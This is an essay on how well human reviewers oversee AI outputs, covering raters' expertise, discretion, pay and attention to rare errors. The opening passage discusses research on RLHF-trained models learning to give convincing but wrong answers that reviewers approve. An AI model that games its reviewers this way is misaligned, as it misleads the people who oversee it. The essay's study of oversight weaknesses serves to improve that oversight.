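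The study became a common reference for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but that conclusion now looks doubtful. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports, based on an examination of the code, that the training setup cut the passages so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer from what remained. The reward model did not see the passage at all. As a result, the model had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly and instead learned to give answers that sounded correct.

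Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, the one that used passages and a general reward model. They used a newer model and gave the full text to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human reviewers or rerun the other two settings.

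The original study is therefore poor evidence about normal training, but it is still useful evidence about reviewers. Careful people approved most of the wrong answers about passages, whatever flaw in the training had produced them. But Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable reviewers, so the results cannot show that experts would have done better. Lack of expertise was probably not the main problem on the passages, because the answer was in a text of about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat fewer words, and a good reader could have found it in half an hour.

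### Experts and crowd workers compared

Some newer studies compare how experts and non-experts judge the same material. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five doctors rated chatbots' answers to questions a patient might ask. The laypeople rated every chatbot favourably, with little difference between them. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the doctors rated those answers as more accurate and complete. The same pattern would be a concern in the swollen calf example, where the reassuring answer is easier to like.

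With Gemini, however, laypeople tended to trust answers more when doctors considered them more accurate. Lay impressions are therefore not always misleading and may be more reliable for some models than for others, although with only 15 raters, the differences between models could be due to chance. The study compares lay views of clarity and trust with doctors' views of accuracy, which is less informative than comparing how many dangerous answers each group would have approved.

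A company also needs a way to tell who is an expert. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers on Prolific who had declared expertise in English got 68.5 percent right, compared with 69.0 percent for those who had not, so selecting workers by declared expertise would not have improved accuracy here. Local students with expertise in English got 80.8 percent, even though English was their second language and the crowd workers were native speakers. The researchers suspect that Prolific's "English language" expertise category did not make clear that it meant linguistics. The students may also have paid more attention.

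Participants in that study interpreted sentences rather than checking an AI system's work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also seems not to have tested people on checking AI work. In it, 165 American crowd workers classified texts using a written set of categories. AI models agreed with other human coders more than the crowd workers did, both on tasks where human coders usually agreed and on tasks where they often didn't. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but the result suggests that a human reviewer with no special training may offer little that a model does not.

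Experts may disagree too. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated AI systems' attempts at emotional support. They agreed closely on the quality labelled "Soothe" (kappa 0.80) but less on "Endorse" (kappa 0.40). The uncertainty range for "Endorse" ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so their agreement on it may have been little better than chance.

For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts, including a communications professor who had led hundreds of empathy workshops, each made 1,050 judgments about conversations. The experts mostly agreed but sometimes didn't, and the researchers concluded that expert judgments should not serve as an answer key. They suggest checking whether crowd workers or models agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. On questions like these, hiring experts changes whose opinions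 shape the model and may make those opinions better informed, but there may be no single right answer.

### Where expertise matters

A company probably loses little by having untrained reviewers check for errors that they can find by comparing an output with a source on the same screen. About four in five crowd workers in the emissions study caught these errors in under a minute. Voting or a second look would catch most of the errors they missed.

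Expertise matters more when a reviewer has to interpret a rule or judge whether a search result really answers the question. The emissions study suggests that printing the rule beside the task is not enough, and Recchia's suggests that 20 minutes of reading may not be enough either. Most participants in both studies were not experts, so the results are better evidence that non-experts struggle than of how much an expert would add.

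Omissions may be even harder to catch, though none of these studies tested them separately. Participants nearly always had something definite to judge, such as a number or a choice between two answers. A rater who checked the warm answer about the swollen calf sentence by sentence might find nothing false, since rest and stretching do help many sore legs. The answer is dangerous because it never mentions a clot.

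Yet catching this error doesn't necessarily take a doctor. Anyone who typed the symptoms and the long flight into a search engine would very likely read about blood clots within a minute. But the rater needs time to search, permission to use the results, and a reason to search. A doctor would recognize a long flight and one swollen calf as a warning without searching. A search would help much less with a mistake in the details of an operation.

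Better models could make this kind of knowledge more important even as they make fewer mistakes. Suppose a model makes 80 errors that reviewers can find by comparison and 20 that require understanding the rules. At the catch rates from the emissions study, a reviewer would miss about 28 of the 100. If the next version made only 10 of the easy errors and 15 of the hard ones, the same reviewer would miss about 12 of 25. Fewer errors would get through, but the reviewer's miss rate would rise from 28 to 49 percent, and about 85 percent of the missed errors would take expertise to find, up from about half.

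## Discretion: reviewers who may only apply the rules

Suppose the company does send the two answers about the swollen calf to a doctor, who sees at once that the warmly worded one is dangerous. This helps only if the doctor can act on it. A reviewer with full discretion is allowed to interpret instructions, ask for context, report unlisted problems, take longer and refuse approval. Many reviewers are allowed to do only some of these things, and some are allowed to do none.

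### A dangerous answer with full marks

The scoring sheet below is invented, but a health chatbot's developer might find each line sensible. The warm answer now suggests seeing a doctor if the leg is no better in a week, in addition to rest and stretching, while the blunt one still warns of a possible clot.

| Line on the sheet | Warm answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the question | 1 | 1 |
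| Contains no false statement | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends no prescription drug | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions when to see a doctor | 1 | 1 |
| Does not diagnose the user | 1 | 0 |
| Has a friendly, reassuring tone | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

The dangerous answer wins even though the doctor has filled in every line as instructed. The ban on diagnosis is presumably meant to stop chatbots from telling people what illness they have, but a strict reader would apply it to any mention of a clot.

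A doctor who could interpret the instructions might decide that a warning is not a diagnosis, but the warm answer would still win by 6 to 5. More time or context wouldn't help this doctor, who is already sure about the danger. To stop the warm answer from winning, the doctor would have to report the missing warning or refuse to approve the answer, and someone would have to act on that.

The share of such dangers that a reviewer stops therefore depends on expertise multiplied by discretion. A doctor who recognises 90 percent of them but can report only half of those will stop 45 percent. A layperson who recognises 50 percent and can report them all will stop 50 percent. Replacing the layperson with the doctor, while restricting the doctor to the sheet, would cost a company more and make its oversight worse.

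### Whose reading counts

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) gave an early account of this problem in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, a study of people who label pictures. They argued that the client's categories usually override whatever the annotators think, whereas earlier researchers had mostly blamed biased labels on the annotators' own prejudices. They spent several weeks at two labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and drew on 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers.

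In one project, the Sofia company sorted photographs of faces by sex, age and ethnicity for a client's facial recognition system. The client allowed seven ethnic labels: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. About 98 percent of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no category for them. The researchers kept asking how anyone could assign such labels from a picture. The annotator who managed the project was surprised by the question. He told them it was easy and that nobody on the team had asked him about it.

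When annotators did have doubts, they passed them upwards. In Buenos Aires, a question went from the annotator to a reviewer, then to a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client. One reviewer there was sure she understood some instructions until the client rejected the work, and she then concluded that she had been wrong. She may have been, but managers at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expects, and under that definition nobody can find a mistake in the client's categories.

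Workers kept deferring to the client even when they had no instructions to follow. The Buenos Aires team that could invent its own vehicle categories was uneasy about the freedom and tried to guess what the client would want. A company that gives reviewers more discretion may therefore see little change at first, particularly if the reviewers' pay still depends on the client's approval.

Miceli and colleagues did not measure whether the labels were accurate. The founder of the Sofia company also proposed which workers to interview there. Many of those workers spoke limited English, so a short answer such as "it's easy" could hide doubt. The researchers don't regard standard categories as harmful in themselves. Several workers with tight deadlines told them that clear instructions and fewer categories made the job easier.

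### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a more general account of what the doctor is missing. They propose that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

1. Causal power: the person can change the system or its effects.
2. Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it.
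3. Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it out, which may be impossible for someone who is exhausted or whose job is so dull that their mind wanders.
4. Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

The doctor with the scoring sheet knows enough and means well, but has no causal power over the danger. A comment box would give the doctor that power only if somebody read the comments. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work.

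They distinguish these from real options that are merely unattractive. A reviewer who must write a report after rejecting an answer still has causal power, but the extra work affects the reviewer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may let a bad output through if they expect to have trouble justifying a rejection. Beck and colleagues found a weak tendency of this kind in their emissions experiment. An organisation can therefore discourage reviewers from using their discretion without formally taking it away.

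The theory also holds that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they meet the first three conditions, so a doctor who cannot record the danger is not responsible for the warm answer's high score. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

Taking away people's choices might also change how they understand their work. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding is about how participants felt, so it only hints that reviewers who can't affect a result may stop trying to understand it.

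The four conditions are more useful as a checklist than as a prediction. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" power and knowledge but don't specify how much is sufficient, which they accept varies by setting. So if an overseer misses an error, one can always say afterwards that one of the conditions did not hold. But the list shows why training alone would not have helped the doctor, and why a better form would not help a reviewer who has never heard of blood clots.

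In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked what would make people willing and able to oversee AI well. They drew on work design theory, the branch of psychology that studies how a job's content and organisation affect the people who do it. Its SMART model lists five features of good work: it is stimulating, lets people master something, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

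Four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better when they used what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, or when they made sure that borderline cases were fair. Some preferred to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

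Afterwards the participants said that they needed to understand their role, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with colleagues and the AI. They then designed interfaces on paper, so the study did not test whether reviewers would catch more errors with them. The easy tests are a reason for caution, because the answers that reviewers most enjoy checking may not be the ones most likely to contain serious mistakes. Still, the participants could choose where to look, whereas a rater who must spend the same few minutes on every answer cannot spend longer on a dangerous one.

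### Reviewers with plenty of discretion

Software developers who use AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks such as changing a program, have far more freedom than most raters. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 such developers. The developers oversaw their agents by configuring them before giving them a task, planning the work with them, watching them run, and reviewing the results.

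A rater usually gets only the last of these. The others matter because they can prevent an error instead of catching it afterward. A developer who sees during planning that the agent has misunderstood the task can correct it in a sentence. Someone who sees only the finished code may have to search hundreds of lines to find the same misunderstanding.

Yet the developers also used their freedom to save effort. They found code written by agents hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky because a faulty program can pass simple tests, as happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

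Checking less may be a sensible use of limited time for much everyday code. The interviews can't show how many errors got through, and the sample was small and unusual. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week. But the developers had the authority, the technical knowledge and an obvious interest in working code, and they still found ways to check less, so discretion allows reviewers to use good judgment but doesn't ensure that they will.

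### Can people do what oversight policies expect?

Green (2021) makes a stronger version of this criticism in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned controversial risk assessment tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some important decisions based on facial recognition.

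Green argues that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them. They may follow bad advice from an algorithm or overrule good advice. In Green's view, the policies are worse than useless, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and let agencies and vendors blame the front-line worker who approved its decision. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, include evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

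This research mostly predates today's chatbots, and much of it concerns predictions that nobody can check when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A nurse who checks the dose in a drafted reply has an easier task, because she can look up the right answer. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and describe the overall record as mixed. "Cannot" is therefore too strong for oversight in general. But Green's demand for evidence seems right, and it applies equally to a company that gives its reviewers a "reject" button and assumes they will press it when they should.

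### What fixed rules do better

If people often use discretion badly, there is a case for giving them less of it. Green thinks public officials need discretion but sets out this case fairly. Rules make decisions more consistent and leave less room for personal prejudice. But judges, teachers and social workers have to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances, and no formula shows how to balance the two.

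The same arguments apply to AI review. If some reviewers treat a warning about a clot as a diagnosis and others don't, an answer's score will depend partly on who reads it. Discretion also gives reviewers more room to act on prejudice. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrules it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Rules also make mistakes easier to trace. An auditor who sees that the blunt answer lost a point under "does not diagnose the user" can ask whether the reviewer misapplied the rule or the company wrote a bad one. A doctor's overall verdict of "unsafe" may be more accurate, but without an explanation it gives the auditor little to examine. The company can also correct a bad rule once for everybody, but it would have to correct bad judgment one reviewer at a time.

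Psychologists have compared fixed rules with expert judgment since the 1950s, and the rules have a good record. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people's health or behaviour with those of mechanical methods, such as formulas. The mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent.

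Paul Meehl, who began this line of research, also gave the standard example of when to ignore a formula. A formula might predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows the person has just broken a leg should overrule it. But people tend to see decisive exceptions where there are none.

These results support scoring sheets only in part. A formula does well when similar cases recur and people later learn the outcomes, so that they can adjust it. Someone who writes a sheet for chatbot answers may never learn what happened to the users, and the next version of the model may make mistakes that the writer has never seen. The studies also compared experts with formulas that were applied perfectly every time, but the emissions experiment showed that reviewers don't always apply rules perfectly.

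An invented example shows how the balance might shift. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the sheet covers 40 of them. Reviewers who use the sheet catch all 40 and raise no false alarms. Reviewers who rely on their own judgment catch 70 percent of harmful answers, whether or not the sheet covers them, but also flag 2 percent of the harmless ones.

| How reviewers work | Harmful answers caught, of 50 | Good answers flagged, of 950 |
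|---|---|---|
| Sheet only | 40 | 0 |
| Own judgment only | 35 | 19 |
| Sheet, plus freedom to report anything else | 47 | 19 |

The sheet beats free judgment here, and would unless it left out more than 15 of the 50 harmful answers. Rules are therefore likely to be more accurate for common, foreseeable errors that are easy to describe, and free judgment for rare or new errors, if the reviewer knows enough to recognise them.

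Using both catches seven more harmful answers than the sheet alone but raises 19 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a harmful answer is at least three times as bad as a false alarm, as it surely is for a possible clot. The company could reduce the false alarms by having a second person check whatever reviewers report under "anything else". No single reviewer's hunch would then decide the matter, which would preserve most of the consistency that makes rules attractive. The calculation is generous, though, because it assumes that reviewers keep looking for other problems while they work through the sheet. Someone who has to complete six lines in five minutes may see only what those lines mention.

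### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires well-designed systems and capable people only for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 obliges providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Sterz and colleagues explain that overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, stop the system, and disregard or reverse its output in any given case. Providers must ensure this only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

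Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to ensure that their overseers have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). These requirements roughly match knowledge and power, two of the conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues, who note that the Act contains little about the overseer's intentions.

Neither duty applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030.

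The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The regulation also weakened a separate duty that covers staff more broadly. Organisations now only have to take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, rather than ensure that they do.

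Even when the duties apply, they will probably not cover most of the raters who compare chatbot answers during training, because those raters are not overseeing a high-risk system in use. They could cover the nurse who approves drafted replies, if the clinic's system counts as high-risk. In that case, software that let the nurse approve a draft but not change or reject it would be very hard to reconcile with Article 14.

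A heavy workload would be harder to challenge. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. It sets no minimum time for each case and does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. A clinic could train the nurse, give them full authority to reject any draft, and still expect 60 approvals an hour. Regulators and, eventually, the courts would have to decide whether that counts as "necessary support".

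## Attention: pay, pace and rare errors

A nurse who is expected to approve 60 drafts an hour has a minute for each one. The nurse may know what a swollen calf can mean and have full authority to reject a draft, but neither helps if they skim past the mention of a long flight. How closely people read depends on what their employer pays for, how fast they have to go, and how often the drafts contain errors. When errors are rare, good pay and plenty of time may not be enough to keep reviewers reading closely.

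### What a piece rate rewards

Suppose a company pays $1 for each answer reviewed, and 5 percent of the answers are wrong. A careful reviewer takes four minutes per answer and misses 20 percent of the errors. A hasty one takes two minutes and misses 70 percent. The careful reviewer earns $15 an hour and the hasty one earns $30.

The company could deduct money for missed errors, but only for the ones it finds. If it rechecks 5 percent of the work, it will find an error the careful reviewer missed about every 133 hours and one the hasty reviewer missed about every 19 hours. To make the two earn the same, it would have to deduct about $333 for each error it found, on a task that pays $1. If it rechecked everything, about $17 would be enough.

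Few companies could fine a reviewer $333 for a one-dollar task, but they can ban the reviewer, which may cost that person far more. This is one reason people on piece rates may work more carefully than the hourly figures suggest.

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but doesn't reward care. It may not remove the pressure to rush, either. Contractors who charge clients by the hour may still set their workers productivity quotas, as Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*.

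### Does more money buy better work?

The best-known early experiments suggested that higher pay doesn't improve the quality of work. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts offered MTurk workers different rates and let them do as many tasks as they liked. Higher rates led workers to do more tasks, but not to do them better. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, point to a possible reason. When Mason and Watts asked workers what the task should pay, they named more than they had received, so those on higher rates didn't feel generously paid.

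The form of payment made more difference. Mason and Watts paid some workers only when they had completed a whole bundle of tasks, and this quota produced better work for less money than a piece rate did. A quota gives people a reason not to stop halfway, but it would help with AI review only if careless work looked unfinished. The software would record a bundle as complete even if the reviewer had only skimmed the answers.

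In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a more encouraging result from a task closer to review. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into articles of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 MTurk workers to find them for 50 cents. After workers accepted the job, the researchers promised some an extra dollar if they found 75 percent of the typos that other workers had found. They gave others the extra dollar unconditionally and offered the rest nothing more.

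Both groups offered the extra dollar found 1.3 more typos on average than the group that wasn't. This lowered the miss rate by 6.5 percentage points, a useful but modest gain. The conditional bonus was much cheaper, because about half the workers didn't earn it.

An unconditional extra dollar may make workers read more closely by giving them more to lose. Ho and colleagues think that workers treat all pay on MTurk as conditional, because a client can reject their work. To test this, they told some workers that finding a single typo would guarantee their basic pay. Among workers offered no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it.

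If so, the earlier results are easier to understand. Ho and colleagues suggest that Mason and Watts's instructions may have already given workers a clear idea of how much was enough, and that tasks in some other studies were so easy that people did them well even for low pay. The size of the bonus also matters. In the proofreading task, a 5-cent bonus made little difference, and one earlier study that found no benefit offered 3 cents. Yin and colleagues found no difference between bonuses of 4 and 32 cents, but their basic pay was one cent, so even the smallest bonus may have been enough to get people's full effort.

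The nature of the task may matter most. Each extra minute people spent proofreading was associated with 0.42 more typos found. Ho and colleagues also asked 400 workers to transcribe short recordings of people with heavy accents, a task where a bonus can lead people to listen again but can't enable them to understand the accent. Workers who took longer did no better, and a bonus didn't help, although workers without one got only about 75 percent of the words right.

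For AI review, this suggests that better pay would help reviewers catch errors that anyone could find by reading more closely, but would do little for errors they lack the knowledge to recognize. This is consistent with the emissions experiment, where the bonus made no difference.

A company that cuts pay partway through a project might get worse work than one that had always paid the lower rate. Yin and colleagues gave people two puzzles, each with five differences to spot between a pair of pictures. For some people, the bonus fell from 32 cents on the first puzzle to 4 cents on the second. The change in their score from the first puzzle to the second was 0.62 differences worse than for people who were offered 4 cents both times.

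### Three ways to pay for the same task

Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared forms of payment directly in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013). Their workers searched for planets around distant stars by marking dips on graphs of each star's brightness. A planet causes such a dip when it passes in front of its star and dims it slightly. The researchers had added artificial dips to a quarter of the graphs so they could measure what the workers missed.

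Researchers randomly assigned 356 MTurk workers to be paid per graph, per minute or per mark, at rates meant to come to about $4.80 an hour. Volunteers on an astronomy website had already examined the same graphs.

| Form of payment | Seconds per graph | Real dips missed | Marks that were wrong | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per graph | 21 | 54.6% | 34.0% | $5.58 |
| Per minute | 35 | 50.3% | 28.7% | $4.80 |
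| Per mark | 28 | 51.5% | 36.5% | $4.80 |
| None (volunteers) | about 50 | 48.2% | 34.4% | none |

Paying workers per graph, a piece rate, led to the fastest work and the most misses, and these workers earned 16 percent more an hour. The difference in misses was modest, considering that people paid per minute took over 60 percent longer. But workers on the piece rate missed far more of the faintest dips than volunteers or workers paid per mark did. If AI review works the same way, a piece rate will most harm reviewers' ability to detect subtle errors.

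Paying people per mark made them mark more readily. They made about 1.9 marks per graph, compared with 1.4 in the other two paid groups, and more of their marks were wrong. A company that paid reviewers for each error they reported should expect more false alarms, although it might accept them if missed errors did enough harm.

None of the payments depended on accuracy, so the most profitable strategy on the piece rate was to click through at the software's limit of five seconds per graph. The average worker took four times as long. Many of those who quit said they were worried about the quality of their work, some because they feared rejection. Workers who are free to stop when unsure may protect data quality by leaving, but a rater who depends on the income may not feel able to leave.

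A flat rate for each task also makes difficult items worth less per hour. Drawing a box around every face in a photograph, for example, takes much longer when there are 14 faces than when there is one. Hettiachchi and colleagues gave crowd workers this task and found that they missed a larger share of the faces as the number rose. Lack of motivation was probably not the main cause, because the problem persisted when the researchers paid for each face or added a bonus. Of the five remedies they first tried, only regular feedback on items with known answers helped. Reviewers might have similar trouble with a long chatbot answer that makes 14 factual claims.

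Generous pay does not guarantee attention either. Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021) paid 564 of MTurk's most highly rated workers more than $22 an hour to take a survey for *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*. They report that 22.3 percent failed at least one attention check. That figure probably overstates the workers' carelessness, because the most common way to fail was to choose anything short of "strongly agree" when asked whether they had paid enough attention. Only 5.5 percent failed the check based on obvious facts, and 4.8 percent finished implausibly fast.

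Very high pay might even be counterproductive on an open platform. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, analysed survey responses from 148 MTurk workers, and 73 percent said a bonus made them try harder. But one worker explained that an unusually well-paid batch makes people rush to do as much as they can before others take the rest. A company could avoid this by assigning each reviewer a fixed share of the work.

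### Paying for judgments of AI outputs

Bonuses are hard to use in RLHF because the company often doesn't know which answer a good reviewer would prefer. One solution is to reward people for predicting what others will choose. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* found in an experiment that this made MTurk workers more accurate. But it would be a risky way to pay for AI review, because a rater who recognises the possible clot but expects most colleagues to prefer the reassuring answer would have a financial reason to choose that answer too.

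*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring whether raters are consistent with themselves. It argues that comparing raters with experts works poorly for preferences because people legitimately differ. Checking consistency is a sensible way to detect someone who clicks at random, but a rater who always chooses the longer or warmer answer without reading it could also be very consistent.

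Another option is to base the bonus on gold items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a test of this on Prolific, using comparisons from a safety dataset. To be confident of the right answers, the researchers measured quality only on comparisons where a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90 percent. These comparisons can identify careless raters, but they are mostly clear-cut, so performance on them is weak evidence of whether a rater would notice a subtle danger that the reward model had missed.

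### 1.2 seconds per claim

Even well-paid reviewers can have too little time to use their skill. The clearest known example is at the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system that checks the test or treatment on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the claim doesn't match, the system flags it, and a Cigna doctor must sign off before the company refuses to pay.

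According to internal documents, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute per claim. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off a group of 50 claims took about ten seconds. "We literally click and submit," the doctor said. Every month the company sent its doctors a spreadsheet showing how many such cases each had handled.

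These reviewers had medical degrees, and one had worked for Cigna for over 30 years, so a lack of qualifications can't explain their speed. Even an expert couldn't assess a patient's case in 1.2 seconds. The usual review, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, often as much as the disputed test. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors and was "not efficient".

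Former employees said that the doctors did not see patients' records, so the doctors lacked information as well as time. Even with ten minutes per claim, they might have had nothing more to read. The system was also much simpler than a modern AI model, because it matched codes against a list.

It isn't clear how many of the decisions were wrong. One patient, himself a physician, appealed to Cigna without success when it refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. He then went to an independent reviewer, who decided seven months after the test that it had been necessary. But Muney said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and a doctor who quickly approves correct decisions does no harm. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal, so few mistakes would have come to its attention.

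Cigna called the story "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine tests, and that a refusal doesn't deprive anyone of care because the patient has already had the test. In a follow-up article, ProPublica replied to several of Cigna's other objections by pointing out that the original story hadn't made the claims Cigna objected to.

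Cigna has since given a fuller defence in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal. It also says the policies, which draw on published research, let the doctors work efficiently. The judge dismissed one of the patients' three claims and let the other two proceed. The dispute over the doctors' reviews was still unresolved in August 2026, when the parties asked in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) for more time to take evidence.

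Cigna's defence resembles the case for scoring sheets. If experts have put enough knowledge into the policy, the doctor only has to confirm that it applies. That may be reasonable for a mismatched code, but then the doctor's qualifications add almost nothing to the decision. A patient who reads the doctor's signature on the letter will assume those qualifications mattered.

Reviewers given more time would not necessarily use it. Workers told Huang and colleagues that when a task has a minimum response time, they often do something else until it has passed. Researchers studying searches for rare objects have also forced people to answer more slowly, with disappointing results.

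### When there is almost nothing to find

As AI systems improve, reviewers spend more of their time checking correct outputs. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, a reviewer who spends four minutes on each answer and catches 80 percent of the errors finds one about every 100 minutes. At 1 percent, finding one takes over eight hours, and at 0.1 percent, about two working weeks.

People are bad at watching for rare signals. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more of the jumps. Later research on vigilance, the psychological term for this kind of sustained attention, also found that people miss a larger share of signals when the signals are rare.

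*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use signals that quickly disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An AI-written answer also stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose mind wanders can reread it. The decline over a long shift might therefore be smaller than the one Mackworth found, although the reviewer also decides when to stop looking.

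That decision seems to depend on how often there has been something to find. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target that was present in either half the images or only 1 percent of them. People missed 7 percent of targets when they were common and 30 percent when they were rare, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in 10 percent of images or fewer.

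*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which even trained radiologists and airport security staff missed more targets when targets were rare. It also lists remedies that have failed, such as making people wait before they answer, showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at, and recording them on video. Having two people search has given mixed results. Planting targets helps, but mainly with finding real targets that look like the planted ones.

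Rewards may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when those targets carried a different reward from common ones, but rarity still affected detection more than reward did.

All of these are visual searches, and reading an answer about a swollen calf is not much like looking for a knife in a suitcase. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) offers a somewhat closer comparison, because students classified pictures of white blood cells one at a time as cancerous or not, and didn't have to search for them. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones on average, even though the researchers had told them the proportion.

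Epping and colleagues then took the majority verdict of seven students on each cell. This reduced errors under most conditions, but it increased misses when 10 percent of the cells were cancerous. Majority voting has this effect when each person misses more than half of the cancerous cells. The students were not specialists, but qualified reviewers could also miss more than half of the errors they look for if those errors are rare enough.

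### Why a better AI can weaken the check on it

Misses can rise without any loss of skill or concentration. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and knows what share of outputs, p, is wrong. Each output gives an impression that is L times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. The reviewer should flag the output if

L > [(1 − p) / p] × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss)

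If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, L must exceed 1 when half the outputs are wrong, 19 when 5 percent are wrong, and 99 when 1 percent are wrong. If the AI is nearly always right, an answer that looks only mildly suspicious is probably fine.

The table shows the effect on a reviewer who is as good at telling right from wrong as reviewer A in the earlier example (sensitivity d′ = 2.59), assuming the reviewer follows the rule perfectly.

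| Share of outputs that are wrong | Miss rate | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs | False alarms per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 49 | 49 |
| 5% | 44% | 22 | 7 |
| 1% | 68% | 7 | 1 |

The miss rate rises nearly sevenfold, even though this reviewer never gets tired and judges every output equally well. Real people also seem to stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, which would raise the miss rate further.

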